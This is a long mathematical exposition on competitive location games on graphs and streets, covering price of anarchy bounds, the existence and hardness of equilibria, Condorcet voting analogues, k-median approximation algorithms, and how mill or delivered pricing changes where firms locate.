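With a facility at each hub, the 2m² leaves are one step away and the consumers along the path travel m² in total, so the cost is 3m². The price of anarchy is therefore at least

$$\frac{(m+1)(2m+1)}{3m}.$$

This is 7.7 when m is 10 and about 68 when m is 100. Fournier and Scarsini's limit of 2 doesn't apply, because here the number of firms stays at two while the network grows.

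Gur and colleagues also give an upper bound for a tree in terms of its size and shape. Let N be the number of vertices, D the diameter (the greatest distance between any two vertices), and suppose the demand at each vertex is between 1 and δ. If D is at least 2, then

$$\text{price of anarchy}\le\frac{4\,\delta\,(N-1)(D+1)}{(D-1)(D+3)} .$$

The proof bounds total travel separately for the planner's placement and the equilibrium. A tree of diameter D contains a path of D + 1 vertices, and wherever the planner puts two facilities, the consumers on that path travel at least (D − 1)(D + 3)/8 in total. The vertex at the centre of the tree is at most (D + 1)/2 from any other, so if both firms were there, total travel would be at most δ(N − 1)(D + 1)/2. Total travel to the 1-median can't exceed that, so the same bound holds for the equilibrium.

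The bound is loose. For the two stars with m = 10, it gives 38.6, about five times the ratio calculated above. It is most useful as a guide to when competition can lead to much more travel than the optimum, which is when the graph is large and demand is very uneven. Travel at equilibrium is lowest on a single star with the largest demand at its hub. If ten vertices with equal demand form a star, total travel is 9 at equilibrium and 8 at the optimum, because the planner's second facility can save only one consumer one step.

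### If equally distant consumers prefer one firm

The argument for trees assumes that consumers who are equally far from both firms divide equally. Gur and colleagues also considered the case where a fraction α > 1/2 of them choose the more attractive firm. If both firms are at the 1-median, the less attractive one serves only (1 − α)W, and it stays only if no branch holds more demand than that. In the two-town example, each branch holds 1,001 of the 2,003 people, so a 51–49 preference is enough to make the less attractive firm leave.

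If more tied consumers choose one firm than the other, there may be no pure equilibrium. In an example from the paper, three vertices in a row have demands of 4, 1 and 4, and two-thirds of tied consumers choose the stronger firm. In the mixed equilibrium, the stronger firm locates in the middle with probability 4/7 and the weaker firm with probability 1/7. Expected total travel is about 4.7, compared with 8 when ties split equally and both firms locate in the middle. Consumers are better off on average because the weaker firm tries to avoid its rival, although a planner could reduce total travel to 1 by placing one firm at each end.

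### Cycles, cacti and street grids

On a cycle, an equilibrium need not exist. Gur and colleagues give the example of six vertices whose demands alternate between 1 and 100. A firm at a vertex with demand 100 loses to a rival at the opposite vertex, and a firm at a vertex with demand 1 loses to a rival at an adjacent vertex. In both cases the rival serves 201 of the 303 consumers. But if one of the large demands rises from 100 to 200, that vertex becomes a winning location, because no rival can serve more than 201 of the 403 consumers.

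Two firms at different vertices of a cycle each serve half of it. In general, then, a vertex is a winning location if no half of the cycle that excludes it contains more than half the demand. Gur and colleagues proved that any such vertex is a 1-median. But not every 1-median is a winning location, since every cycle has a 1-median and some have no equilibrium.

Many graphs combine cycles with dead-end roads. Gur and colleagues cut such graphs at every vertex whose removal would disconnect them. The resulting pieces fit together like a tree, and the firms must locate in its central piece or at a vertex where pieces meet. Consumers outside the central piece can be counted at the vertex through which they enter it, which leaves a smaller problem. If the central piece is a cycle, the test for cycles solves this smaller problem. The method covers every cactus, a graph in which each edge belongs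 to at most one cycle, and any equilibrium on a cactus is again at a 1-median.

The argument for a street grid is simpler. Suppose consumers live at street corners, and more than half the demand is east of a firm's corner. A rival one block further east is closer to all those consumers and wins more than half the market. The same applies to the other three directions, so at equilibrium no more than half the demand can lie in any one direction from a firm. A location that meets this condition also minimizes total travel, because grid distance is the sum of an east–west part and a north–south part.

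*Condorcet winners on median spaces* (Buechel, 2013) extends this argument to consumers who don't choose purely by distance. It assumes only that when one location is on a consumer's way to another, the consumer prefers the nearer one. Two people at the same address can then disagree about which of two shops to use. Any equilibrium still has both firms at the median, but an equilibrium may not exist. In Buechel's example, three people live at three different corners of a square block. The median is the occupied corner between the other two, and it loses to the empty corner opposite if the people at those two corners both prefer the empty one. Every other corner also loses to some rival location, so there is no equilibrium.

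### When the equilibrium is not a 1-median

On any graph, there is a simple link between the firms' sales and the cost to consumers when the firms are at neighbouring vertices. Each consumer is one step closer to one of the firms or equally far from both. If y and v are neighbours, then

$$C(v)-C(y)=\text{demand closer to }y-\text{demand closer to }v ,$$

where C is total travel to a single facility at that vertex. If y is a winning location, the right-hand side can't be negative, so no neighbouring vertex has a lower cost. Gur and colleagues conclude that every equilibrium location is at least a local 1-median. They left open whether it must be the best location on the whole graph.

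The equilibrium need not be the best single location. Hansen, Thisse and Wendell (1986), in *Equivalence of Solutions to Network Location Problems*, had already found that on general networks the two problems share only their local solutions. To see how they can differ, suppose there is a town of 700 people, an empty crossroads, and ten villages of 100 people each. Every village has a 1.1-kilometre road to the town and a 1-kilometre road to the crossroads, and there are no other roads.

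If one firm is at the crossroads, a rival in the town wins only the 700 townspeople, because all the villagers are slightly closer to the crossroads. A rival in a village, or on one of its roads, wins at most that village and the town, which have 800 of the 1,700 people. The crossroads beats every other location, so both firms must be there in equilibrium. The villagers travel 1 kilometre and the townspeople 2.1, for a total of 2,470 person-kilometres. A single facility in the town would reduce this to 1,100. (Cutting the roads into 100-metre edges gives the unit edges that Gur and colleagues assume.)

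The crossroads is a local 1-median because moving towards any village takes the facility further from the other nine. To reach the town, a facility has to pass through locations that are worse for consumers overall. On trees and street grids, a facility can always reach a 1-median without passing through worse locations. On a cycle this is not always possible, but Gur and colleagues prove separately that a cycle has no equilibrium at a location that is only a local 1-median.

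| Graph | Is there always a two-firm equilibrium? | Must both firms be at a 1-median? |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | Yes | Yes |
| Street grid | Yes | Yes |
| Strongly chordal graph | Yes | Yes |
| Cycle or cactus | No | Yes |
| Any graph | No | No |

Strongly chordal graphs include trees and also graphs with many triangles. Gur and colleagues proved that the equilibrium locations on these graphs are exactly the 1-medians. Buechel attributes the corresponding result for street grids to Bandelt and Barthélemy. All these results are for two firms; with three, a tree may have no equilibrium.

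### Closing a road

In traffic networks, closing a road can sometimes shorten everybody's journey, which is called the Braess paradox. Gur and colleagues proved that when two firms compete on a tree, a cycle or a cactus, closing a road can't reduce total travel at the worst equilibrium. Suppose both firms are at v before the closure and at v′ afterwards. Before the closure, v was a 1-median, so total travel to v′ was at least as large as total travel to v. Closing a road can't shorten any trip to v′, so total travel after the closure is at least as large as before. They also showed that if there was an equilibrium before the closure, there is one afterwards, as long as the graph remains connected.

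On a ring of six vertices with one consumer at each, for example, every pair of locations is an equilibrium because each firm always serves half the ring. Total travel is 9 in the worst equilibrium, where both firms are at the same vertex, and 4 in the best, where they are at opposite vertices. Closing one road turns the ring into a path of six vertices, where total travel is still 9 in the worst equilibrium but rises to 6 in the best.

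This result also makes it easier to find the worst cases. If a graph has a cycle, consumers can always reach the planner's facilities without using one of the cycle's edges. Removing that edge leaves the planner's cost unchanged and can't lower the cost of the worst equilibrium, so the price of anarchy can't fall. Repeating this eventually leaves a tree, so the upper bound for trees also applies to cycles and cacti.

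### One facility or two as the yardstick

Gur and colleagues point out that on graphs where two competing firms choose a 1-median, they never cause more travel than the best single facility would. The ratio of travel under competition to travel under a planner with one facility is therefore 1, even in the two-town example, where the usual price of anarchy is about 1,000.

They compare this with a result by Roughgarden and Tardos on road traffic. Selfish drivers can cause much more delay than a central controller would, but no more than the controller would cause with twice as much traffic. Both comparisons offset the advantage of central control by giving the planner a harder task. In the location game, the planner has one facility to place instead of two.

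Which comparison is more useful depends on the decision. If a town has one clinic at the 1-median and is considering whether to let a competitor open, the single-facility comparison predicts that travel won't increase, but also that it usually won't fall. If the town could open a second clinic itself, the price of anarchy shows how much travel it could save by choosing both sites. At equilibrium, the firms have paid for two facilities while consumers get the benefit of one, and a ratio of 1 hides that waste. (Any benefit from lower prices or better service is outside the model.)

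### Equilibrium locations as winners of a vote

A winning location for a firm is also a site that no other site could defeat if residents voted on where to put a public facility, each choosing the closer of two proposed sites. Such a site is called a Condorcet point, after the eighteenth-century voting theorist. In *Algorithms for Voting and Competitive Location on a Network*, Hansen and Labbé (1988) use the same calculation for both problems, treating the demand at each vertex as either the number of voters or the purchasing power of customers.

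The two problems can have different solutions when some people are equally far from both sites. *Localización mediante votos en redes* (Campos Rodríguez, 2000) distinguishes an absolute majority, more than half of all voters, from a simple majority, more votes than the other side. Under the usual definition, a site is a Condorcet point unless an absolute majority prefers another site. In the location game, tied consumers split evenly between the firms, so a rival site needs only a simple majority to win more than half the market. If 40% of consumers are closer to the rival site, 30% are closer to the current one and 30% are tied, a firm at the rival site gets 55% of the market. The current site can therefore be a Condorcet point without being an equilibrium location. But every equilibrium location is a Condorcet point, so any limit on the cost of Condorcet points also applies to equilibria.

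*Outcomes of voting and planning in single facility location problems* (Labbé, 1985) proves that Condorcet points and 1-medians coincide on a cactus whenever a Condorcet point exists. On general networks they can differ, as the crossroads example shows. *Outcome of Majority Voting in Multiple Undesirable Facility Location Problems* (Yamaguchi, 2011) reports that Hansen and Thisse found an upper limit in 1981 on the ratio of a Condorcet point's total travel distance to a 1-median's. A short argument gives a limit of 3.

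Let c be a Condorcet point and m a 1-median. At most half the consumers are closer to m than to c, so each of them can be paired with a different consumer who is at least as close to c as to m. In each pair, let p be the distance to m for the consumer closer to m, and q the distance to m for the partner. The partner travels at most q to c, so the distance between m and c is at most 2q by way of the partner's home. The other consumer can reach c by way of m, travelling at most p + 2q. Together the pair travel at most p + 3q to c, which is at most three times the p + q they would travel to m. Consumers without a partner travel no further to c than to m, so total travel to c is at most three times the minimum.

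No limit below 3 holds for every network. The ratio in the crossroads example is about 2.2. With a hundred villages, 9,700 people in the town and roads of 1.01 kilometres from the villages to the town, the crossroads is still the only equilibrium location and the ratio rises to 2.9. It approaches 3 as this pattern continues.

The same number appears in research on voting rules that use voters' rankings of the options but not their distances from them. In *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020) found a rule whose choice always keeps total distance within three times the minimum. Earlier work had shown that no deterministic rule can guarantee less. Typical results may be much better than these worst cases. *The wisdom of voters* reports experiments with facilities placed in a plane, where total distance at the Condorcet solution was very close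 to the minimum.

If there is no Condorcet point, one alternative is a Simpson point, the site that minimizes the largest vote any other site can win against it. A Simpson point suits a firm that has to commit to a site before its rival arrives, though it isn't an equilibrium location. The simplest case without a Condorcet point is three consumers spaced evenly around a ring, because wherever a facility stands, some other site is closer to two of them.

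Bandelt and Labbé (1986), in *How bad can a voting location be*, showed that on a cactus, at most two-thirds of users prefer any one other site to a Simpson point, and total travel to a Simpson point is at most twice the minimum. On a general network with n users, every site may have a rival that all but one of the users prefer, and total travel to a Simpson point can be n − 1 times the minimum. The pairing argument fails here because too few people are at least as close to the Simpson point as to the 1-median.

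Voting doesn't solve the problem of placing two facilities either. Yamaguchi notes that if people vote on pairs of sites, total travel to the winning pair can be any multiple of total travel to the 2-median, even on a line. Suppose two people live at kilometre 0, two at kilometre 1 and one at kilometre 1,000. A pair of facilities at 0 and 1 can't lose a vote, because four of the five people already live at a facility. The fifth travels 999 kilometres. Moving one of the facilities to kilometre 1,000 would reduce total travel to 2 kilometres, but the two people who lost their facility would outvote the one who gained it.

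## Several firms on a graph: multiple equilibria, or none

When two firms compete on a tree, both can settle at the best site for a single facility. With three or more firms, some graphs have no equilibrium, and on others consumers travel many times as far in one equilibrium as in another. Dürr and Nguyen studied both problems in *Nash equilibria in Voronoi games on graphs* (2007).

As in the two-firm game, firms and consumers are at the vertices of a graph. The graph has N vertices with one consumer at each, and there are k < N firms. If several firms tie as the closest to a consumer, that consumer is split equally among them. Fournier and Scarsini instead split the consumer among the tied locations first, then among the firms at each location, and this difference can determine whether an equilibrium exists.

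### Three firms on a ring of four

The smallest ring without an equilibrium has four vertices, A, B, C and D in order, and three firms. Suppose the firms start at A, B and C. The firm at B serves only its own vertex, while the firms at A and C each serve their own vertex and half of D, for 1.5 consumers each.

The firm at B gains by moving to A. The consumers at B and D are then equally far from all three firms, so the firm that moved serves 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3, or 7/6. The firm at C now serves 5/3 and can increase this to 2 by moving to B. That leaves one consumer for each firm at A, and either can get 1.5 by moving to C, which puts the firms back at A, B and C. If all three were at one vertex, each would serve 4/3 and could get 2 by moving one step, so that isn't an equilibrium either.

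Total travel is 1, the planner's minimum, when the firms are at three different vertices, and 2 at the other two stages. In every round, the firms return to the planner's optimum and then leave it.

Under Fournier and Scarsini's rule, the firm at B would still serve exactly one consumer after moving to A, so it would have no reason to move, and the planner's placement would be an equilibrium.

Under either rule, there is a mixed equilibrium in which each firm picks one of the four vertices at random, since all four are then equally good for any firm. Expected total travel in this equilibrium is 1.75.

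Dürr and Nguyen also give an example with two firms and nine vertices. Wherever one firm stands, the other can find a vertex where it serves at least five of the nine consumers, so the firm with the smaller share always moves.

### Why there is no quick test for an equilibrium

Checking whether a given placement is an equilibrium is easy, because each firm has only N vertices to consider. Finding an equilibrium can be much harder. Dürr and Nguyen proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete when k can be any number. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that solves any of these problems in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Such an algorithm for one would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of them and would mean that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

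The proof starts from a known NP-complete problem called 3-Partition. It gives 3m numbers that add up to mB, each between B/4 and B/2, and asks whether they can form m groups of three that each add up to B. Dürr and Nguyen turn the numbers into a map. Each number becomes a town with a population in proportion to it, and every possible trio of towns has a site next to all three. A separate district is a more populous copy of the nine-vertex example. There are m + 1 firms, which can locate only at the trio sites or in the district. (Extra vertices then convert this map into an ordinary graph with one consumer per vertex and no restriction on sites.)

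If the numbers can form the required groups, m firms take the matching sites and serve equal populations. The remaining firm has the district to itself, and no firm gains by moving. If the numbers can't form the groups, some firm among the towns serves less than a full share. The populations are set so that this firm would do better in the district, where it can always win five-ninths of the consumers. But when two firms are in the district, one of them can always gain by moving, so there is no equilibrium. A fast way to decide whether an equilibrium exists would therefore solve 3-Partition quickly.

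Without an equilibrium, the price of anarchy and the related ratios are undefined. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can determine for every graph and every k whether these ratios are defined. Theorems about all graphs assume that an equilibrium exists, so their bounds on the inefficiency of competition don't cover markets like the ring of four, where firms keep moving.

This hardness result is for the worst case over graphs and numbers of firms. With three firms and 1,000 vertices there are a billion placements, which a computer can check one by one, but with ten firms there are 10³⁰. On streets and rings, there are quick tests for an equilibrium with any number of firms. The difficulty also depends on the rules of the game. In *Voronoi Choice Games*, Boppana, Hod and colleagues (2016) gave each firm its own short list of permitted points on a ring. An equilibrium always exists if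 consumers use the nearest firm in either direction and all the permitted points are different, but if consumers can travel only one way round, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

Firms that repeatedly move to their best available vertex may never stop, as on the ring of four. Dürr and Nguyen showed that on a ring the firms always stop if those sharing a vertex serve nobody. A firm alone at its vertex then serves half the combined length of the two gaps beside it, so it moves only into a gap longer than those two together. The move splits the long gap and merges the two it left into one that is still shorter than the long gap was, so the moves must eventually end. Under this rule, the firms on the ring of four stop at three different vertices, which is the planner's optimum.

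### How far apart two equilibria can be

Dürr and Nguyen introduced the social cost discrepancy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the best. They proved that on some graphs it is at least of order √(N/k), and that on any connected graph with an equilibrium it is at most of order √(kN).

A ring with k hubs shows how the lower bound arises. Each hub has b leaves, which are dead-end vertices attached directly to it, and 2a + 1 ordinary vertices separate neighbouring hubs. The graph therefore has k(2a + b + 2) vertices, as many as Dürr and Nguyen's construction.

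One equilibrium has a firm at every hub, and another has a firm halfway between each pair of neighbouring hubs. A firm at a halfway point serves half the leaves at each of the two hubs, b in total. It can't gain by moving towards one hub, because it wins the other half of the leaves there but loses its half at the other hub. It also can't gain by moving to a hub further away, where it again serves b leaves but fewer ordinary vertices.

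For consumers, the two equilibria are very different. Total travel per hub is

$$b+(a+1)^2\quad\text{with firms at the hubs,}\qquad b(a+2)+(a+1)^2\quad\text{with firms halfway between.}$$

With a = 10 and b = 100, these are 221 and 1,321, so consumers travel about six times as far in the worse equilibrium. Every firm serves 122 consumers in both, so no firm has a reason to prefer the better one. If b = a², the ratio grows roughly as a/2, which is of order √(N/k).

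The upper bound holds because two equilibria can't be very far apart on the map. In any equilibrium, a firm could move to the vertex of the firm with the most consumers and serve at least half as many as that firm did. So no firm serves more than twice as many consumers as another, and every firm serves more than N/2k.

Suppose that in an old equilibrium, nobody in a group of neighbouring catchments travels further than r. If a new equilibrium had no firm near this group, its least successful firm, which serves at most N/k consumers, could move into the middle of the group and win at least two whole catchments, which together have more than N/k consumers. So the new equilibrium must have a firm within 6r of every old firm location in the group, and no consumer there travels more than 6r further than before.

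We now compare this increase with the old cost. If r is small, the increase per person is small, and everyone who isn't at a facility was already travelling at least one step. If r is large, the old cost was large too, because somebody travelled r steps and there is a consumer at every vertex along the route. These consumers contributed about r²/2 to the old cost, or at least 1/k of that if several firms served them. Balancing the two cases bounds the ratio of the increase to the old cost by order √(kN).

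For a fixed number of firms k, both bounds grow like √N, so only the constant factor is unknown. If k also grows, the bounds differ by a factor of k, and Dürr and Nguyen left that gap open. Fournier and Scarsini's limit of 2 doesn't apply, because it holds only as k grows on a fixed road network.

### Is the planner's optimum a fair comparison?

Dürr and Nguyen proposed the discrepancy partly because they thought it might be unfair to compare an equilibrium with the planner's optimum, which selfish players may be unable to reach. The discrepancy compares only equilibria, and they describe it as a measure of the "degree of choice" in a game.

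On any one graph, the price of anarchy is the price of stability multiplied by the discrepancy. This doesn't carry over to worst-case bounds, because different graphs may be worst for each ratio. The objection about fairness applies only to the price of stability, since a licensing office could remove the rest of the loss by suggesting a better equilibrium. On the ring of hubs with a = 10 and b = 100, the planner also puts facilities at the hubs, so the optimum is an equilibrium, the price of stability is 1, and the objection doesn't apply.

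The two-town example with two firms is the opposite case. Both firms locate at the middle house in the only equilibrium, so the discrepancy is 1 while the price of anarchy is about 1,000. It may be unfair to blame the firms for the extra travel, but a town that can choose the sites itself needs to know how much travel it could save, which the discrepancy doesn't show. It is better to use the discrepancy alongside the price of anarchy than in place of it.

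### Rings and hypercubes

On a ring with one consumer at each vertex, the loss is much smaller. In *Voronoi games on cycle graphs*, Mavronicolas, Monien and colleagues (2008) found a price of anarchy of 9/4. According to Stylianou (2025) in *Voronoi Games on the Discrete Hypercube*, they also proved that an equilibrium exists exactly when k is at most 2N/3 or equal to N. Gur and colleagues found the same figure for two firms on a path, but the bound on a ring holds for every k below N that has an equilibrium.

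A short calculation shows why. As on a road network, no gap between neighbouring locations can be longer than 2N/k at equilibrium. Consumers in a gap of length g travel at most g²/4 in total, so total travel is at most N²/2k. The planner's k gaps cost at least N²/4k − k/4, where the k/4 allows for gaps with an odd number of steps. Dividing gives

$$\text{price of anarchy}\le\frac{2}{1-(k/N)^2}.$$

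This equals 9/4 when there are three vertices per firm and approaches 2 as the ring gets longer. With fewer than three vertices per firm, counting the possible gaps gives an upper bound of 2. For every even k, the cost ratio reaches 9/4 on a ring of 3k vertices when the firms sit in pairs six steps apart, where the planner would put single facilities three steps apart. If k divides N, the planner's even spacing is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1.

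A hypercube is as symmetrical as a ring, but a firm on it can move in many more directions. Its vertices are all the possible sets of answers to q yes/no questions, and the distance between two vertices is the number of questions on which they differ. Stylianou treats the firms as political candidates, with one voter at each of the 2^q vertices.

Two candidates are in equilibrium wherever they stand, because by symmetry each always gets half the votes. For three candidates, Feldmann and colleagues found an equilibrium for every odd q, and Day and Johnson proved that there is none for any even q, including q = 2, where the hypercube is the ring of four. Stylianou proved Day and Johnson's conjecture that four candidates are in equilibrium exactly when two answer yes and two answer no to every question. From any other placement, at least one candidate can gain by giving the answer to each question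 that is less popular among the other three.

With three questions and four candidates, the theorem's condition holds when two candidates answer no to everything and two answer yes to everything. The total distance between voters and their nearest candidates is then 6. The condition can also hold with the candidates at four different vertices, which gives a total of 4, the planner's minimum. No equilibrium has a total above 6, so the price of anarchy is 3/2 and the price of stability is 1.

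Day and Johnson conjecture that for any fixed number of candidates, five or more, no equilibrium exists once q is large enough. This was still open for every such number in October 2025. If the conjecture is true, then for each of these numbers, ratios based on pure equilibria are undefined on all large enough hypercubes.

### Computing the planner's optimum

Finding the planner's optimum, the k-median problem, is NP-hard. For a few facilities, a program can try every set of sites. For larger k, computer scientists use approximation algorithms, which run efficiently and always find a placement whose total distance from customers to their nearest facilities is at most α times the minimum.

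One of the simplest is local search, which starts with any k sites and replaces up to ℓ of them at a time whenever this reduces total travel. Arya and colleagues proved that when it stops, total travel is at most 3 + 2/ℓ times the minimum, as Buhai, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Better-than-2 Approximation for k-Median Part II*. If only one facility moves at a time, the factor is 5. This process resembles competition, since facilities move one by one until no move helps. But each move has to reduce total travel, which keeps the final total within 5 times the minimum, whereas firms that move to increase their market share can raise it above the minimum by an unlimited factor.

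Before 2025, the best guaranteed approximation factor for k-median was 2.613. *A (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithm for Metric k-Median* (Cohen-Addad, Grandoni and colleagues, 2025) reduced it to 2 + ε for any positive ε. Three groups went below 2 in October 2026. *Iterative Randomized Rounding for k-Median in General and Euclidean Metrics* (Byrka, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reached 1.9999, and *A Better-than-2 Approximation for k-Median Part I* (Buhai, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) reached 1.95. An internal OpenAI model proved a factor of 1 + 2/e + ε, or about 1.736. Jain, Mahdian and Saberi had shown in 2002 that no efficient algorithm can do better than 1 + 2/e unless P = NP, so this is the best possible factor for the general problem.

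In the general k-median problem, the possible sites can be separate from consumers' homes. In the Voronoi game they are the same vertices, and the known limit on the approximation factor is lower, at 1 + 1/e (about 1.368), so a better algorithm may exist. According to Byrka and colleagues, Anand and Lee already achieve a factor of 1.546 for this version, but the running time may grow very quickly with k. If distances are measured in straight lines on a flat map, efficient algorithms can get as close to the optimum as desired.

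An approximate benchmark makes competition look better than it is. Let E be the cost of an equilibrium and A the cost of the algorithm's placement. Since A is at least the minimum and at most α times the minimum,

$$\frac{E}{A}\;\le\;\text{true ratio}\;\le\;\alpha\,\frac{E}{A}.$$

| Guaranteed factor (α) | Highest true ratio if the measured ratio is 1.2 | Lowest measured ratio if the true ratio is 2 |
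|---|---|---|
| 2.613 (before 2025) | 3.14 | 0.77 |
| 2 (2025) | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1.736 (October 2026) | 2.08 | 1.15 |

Even with the best guarantee, a market where consumers travel twice as far as necessary could appear only 15% worse than the optimum. A measured ratio below 1 means only that the algorithm found a worse placement than the firms did.

On a particular map, a researcher can often narrow the range by also calculating a lower limit on the planner's cost. Byrka and colleagues' algorithm starts from a relaxed problem that allows fractional facilities, such as half a facility at each of two sites. The relaxed problem is easy to solve, and its minimum cost can't exceed the planner's. If an equilibrium costs 120, the algorithm's placement costs 100 and the relaxed minimum is 98, the true ratio is between 1.20 and about 1.22. On some maps the relaxed minimum is only about half the planner's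 cost, so the range stays wide.

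## When firms also set prices

In the games so far, prices were fixed, so firms chose locations only to win consumers. When firms also set prices, location affects how much they can charge. Under mill pricing, each firm charges every consumer the same price, and consumers pay for their own travel. Two firms on a street may then locate too far apart instead of too close together. Under delivered pricing, each firm ships the good and can quote a different price at each consumer's location. The planner's placement is then an equilibrium.

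The standard models have two stages. Firms first choose locations at the same time, then see their rivals' locations and choose prices. Each firm picks its location with the later prices in mind.

### Mill pricing

Hotelling assumed that travel costs are proportional to distance. Suppose travelling the whole street costs 1 and producing the good costs nothing. Two firms at equal distances from the ends would each charge 1, serve half the street and earn 1/2. But if the firms are a distance D apart, either one can cut its price to just below 1 − D and attract even the customers at its rival's door. It would then serve the whole street and earn almost 1 − D, which is more than 1/2 if the firms are less than half the street apart.

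D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that two firms at different points, equally far from the ends, have equilibrium prices only if both are in the outer quarters of the street. Of these pairs, the planner's placement, at 1/4 and 3/4, has the firms closest together. Wherever the proof's conditions hold with strict inequality, each firm gains by moving inwards, so the firms move towards locations where there are no equilibrium prices. According to Pitchik and Osborne (1987), Vickrey had noticed this problem in 1964. Their paper, *Equilibrium in Hotelling's Model of Spatial Competition*, studies the same game with randomised prices.

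D'Aspremont and colleagues then assumed that travelling a distance x costs cx², so a journey twice as long costs four times as much. Equilibrium prices now exist for every pair of locations. If one firm is a distance a from the left end and the other is b from the right end, the left-hand firm's price and profit are

$$p=c\,(1-a-b)\left(1+\frac{a-b}{3}\right),\qquad \pi=\frac{c\,(1-a-b)(3+a-b)^2}{18}.$$

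The factor 1 − a − b is the distance between the firms, and prices fall to zero as it shrinks to zero. The table shows the case where c = 1 and the rival stays at 3/4.

| Firm's location | Its price | Its share | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.688 | 45.8% | 0.315 |
| 1/4 | 0.500 | 50.0% | 0.250 |
| 1/2 | 0.271 | 54.2% | 0.147 |

A firm that moves towards its rival still wins consumers, but its price falls so much that its profit drops. Its profit decreases in a for every pair of locations, so both firms go to the ends of the street, an outcome economists call maximum differentiation. There, each firm charges 1 and earns 1/2.

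When c = 1, consumers on a half-interval of length h have a total quadratic travel cost of h³/3. With firms at the two ends, there are two half-intervals of length 1/2, for a total of 1/12. The total is the same with both firms at the centre, as in the fixed-price game, because there are again two half-intervals of length 1/2. The planner's placement has four half-intervals of length 1/4, for a total of 1/48. Total travel cost in both competitive outcomes is therefore four times the minimum, and total distance travelled is twice the minimum.

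Consumers pay more in total when the firms are at the ends, because firms that are farther apart compete less on price. On average a consumer pays 1 for the good and 1/12 for travel. If a town required the firms to locate at 1/4 and 3/4 but let them set prices, the average consumer would pay 1/2 for the good and 1/48 for travel, less than half as much in total. The planner's benchmark doesn't count the fall in price, because a lower price only moves money from firms to consumers.

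On a ring road, the same tendency to keep away from rivals can be harmless. *Spatial multiproduct competition* (Kilani and de Palma, 2023) recounts Economides's 1989 result that, with quadratic travel costs, k firms with one outlet each space themselves evenly around a ring of length 1 and charge c/k². A planner would also space the outlets evenly. The results differ on a street because each firm can retreat to an end.

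These results depend on the exact form of the travel cost. D'Aspremont and colleagues say they found another cost function that also rises more than proportionally with distance, but for which some locations have no equilibrium prices.

### Delivered pricing

Some industries, such as cement and steel, deliver to the customer and can charge different prices at different addresses. *A Unified Model of Spatial Price Discrimination* (Eleftheriou and Michelacakis, 2020) cites evidence from 1981 that firms price this way where transport makes up at least 5% of total costs. Some countries, including the US under the Robinson–Patman Act of 1936, forbid price differences that delivery costs don't justify.

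Suppose every consumer buys one unit from the cheapest source, production is free and delivery costs 1 per kilometre. Firms compete separately for each address. The nearest firm can win the sale by charging just under the second-nearest firm's delivery cost, and it has no reason to charge less. This result goes back to Hoover in 1936. If the nearest firm is 2 kilometres away and the next is 5 kilometres away, the consumer pays about 5 and the nearest firm makes a profit of about 3.

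If the nearest firm closed, that consumer's delivery distance would rise from 2 to 5, an increase equal to the firm's profit on the sale. Adding up all the consumers a firm serves gives its total profit:

$$\pi_i=C(\text{all facilities except }i)-C(\text{all facilities}),$$

where C is the social cost, now the total delivery distance. Consumers who use other firms don't affect the difference, because their deliveries would be the same without firm i.

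The first term depends only on the other firms, so firm i's choice of location doesn't affect it. Firm i therefore earns the most at the location that minimizes the social cost, given its rivals' locations. At the planner's placement, no single move can reduce the social cost, so no firm can gain by moving. This makes the placement an equilibrium, and the price of stability is 1.

On the two-firm street, if a rival at 3/4 serves everyone alone, the total delivery distance is 5/16. A second firm at 1/4 reduces this to 1/8 and earns the difference, 3/16. If it moved to the centre, the total distance would be 11/64 and it would earn only 9/64. Its share would rise from 50% to 62.5%, but it would make less on each sale to most of its customers.

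With a fixed price, only consumers at the boundary of a firm's catchment affect its decision. Under delivered pricing, by contrast, a consumer at the boundary earns the firm no profit because two firms can deliver there at the same cost, while shortening deliveries within the catchment adds directly to profit. Each firm therefore moves to the median of its catchment, as the planner would want.

On an evenly populated street, this leaves the planner's placement as the only equilibrium. No two firms share a point, since both would earn nothing there. Each firm is at the midpoint of its catchment, so the half-intervals on either side of it are equal. The two half-intervals in the gap between neighbouring firms are also equal, so all 2k half-intervals have the same length, which gives the planner's placement. The price of anarchy is therefore 1, compared with 2 for two firms at a fixed price.

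Placing the firms at 1/4 and 3/4, as the planner would, halves the cost of delivery compared with placing both at the centre, but doubles what consumers pay. Each consumer pays the distance to the further firm, so someone at the end of the street pays 3/4 and someone at the centre pays 1/4. Consumers pay 1/2 in total, of which 1/8 covers delivery and 3/8 is profit. With both firms at the centre, delivery costs 1/4 and competition eliminates profit, so consumers pay only 1/4 in total. No other placement of two firms gives consumers a smaller bill, because the distance to the further firm is at least the average of the two distances, and the total distance from all consumers to any one point is at least 1/4.

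### Networks and many firms

In *Competition of Firms* (1986), Hurter and Lederer set up this game for two firms in a region of the plane and proved that an equilibrium exists. Lederer and Thisse extended the analysis to networks in *Competitive location on networks under delivered pricing* (1990), where the two firms also choose a production technology. In *Spatial competition in networks under delivered pricing* (2005), Dorta-González, Santos-Peñate and Suárez-Vega allowed any number of firms. In their model, consumers live at the vertices, and the cost of producing a unit can depend on the firm and its location but not on how much the firm produces. The social cost then includes both production and delivery costs, and the profit formula still holds.

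They also proved that firms need to consider only vertices, provided that each extra kilometre of delivery costs no more than the one before. As a firm moves along a road, its delivery cost to any consumer is then a concave function of its position (the graph never curves upwards). The social cost is a sum of such functions, so it is concave too. A concave function on an interval is lowest at one of the ends, so a vertex at one end of the road is at least as good as any point along it.

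This gives a simple way to find an equilibrium. The firms start at any vertices and take turns moving to the vertex where they earn most. Every profitable move reduces the social cost by exactly the firm's gain, so no placement can recur. Since there are finitely many placements, the moves eventually stop at an equilibrium. In the fixed-price game, by contrast, three firms on a ring of four vertices can keep moving for ever.

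If all firms have the same costs, minimising the social cost is the k-median problem, so an exact solution to that problem is also an equilibrium. An approximate solution may not be an equilibrium, but it is a good starting point because every later move reduces the social cost. Firms that start within a factor of 1.736 of the optimum will stop at an equilibrium at least as close to it.

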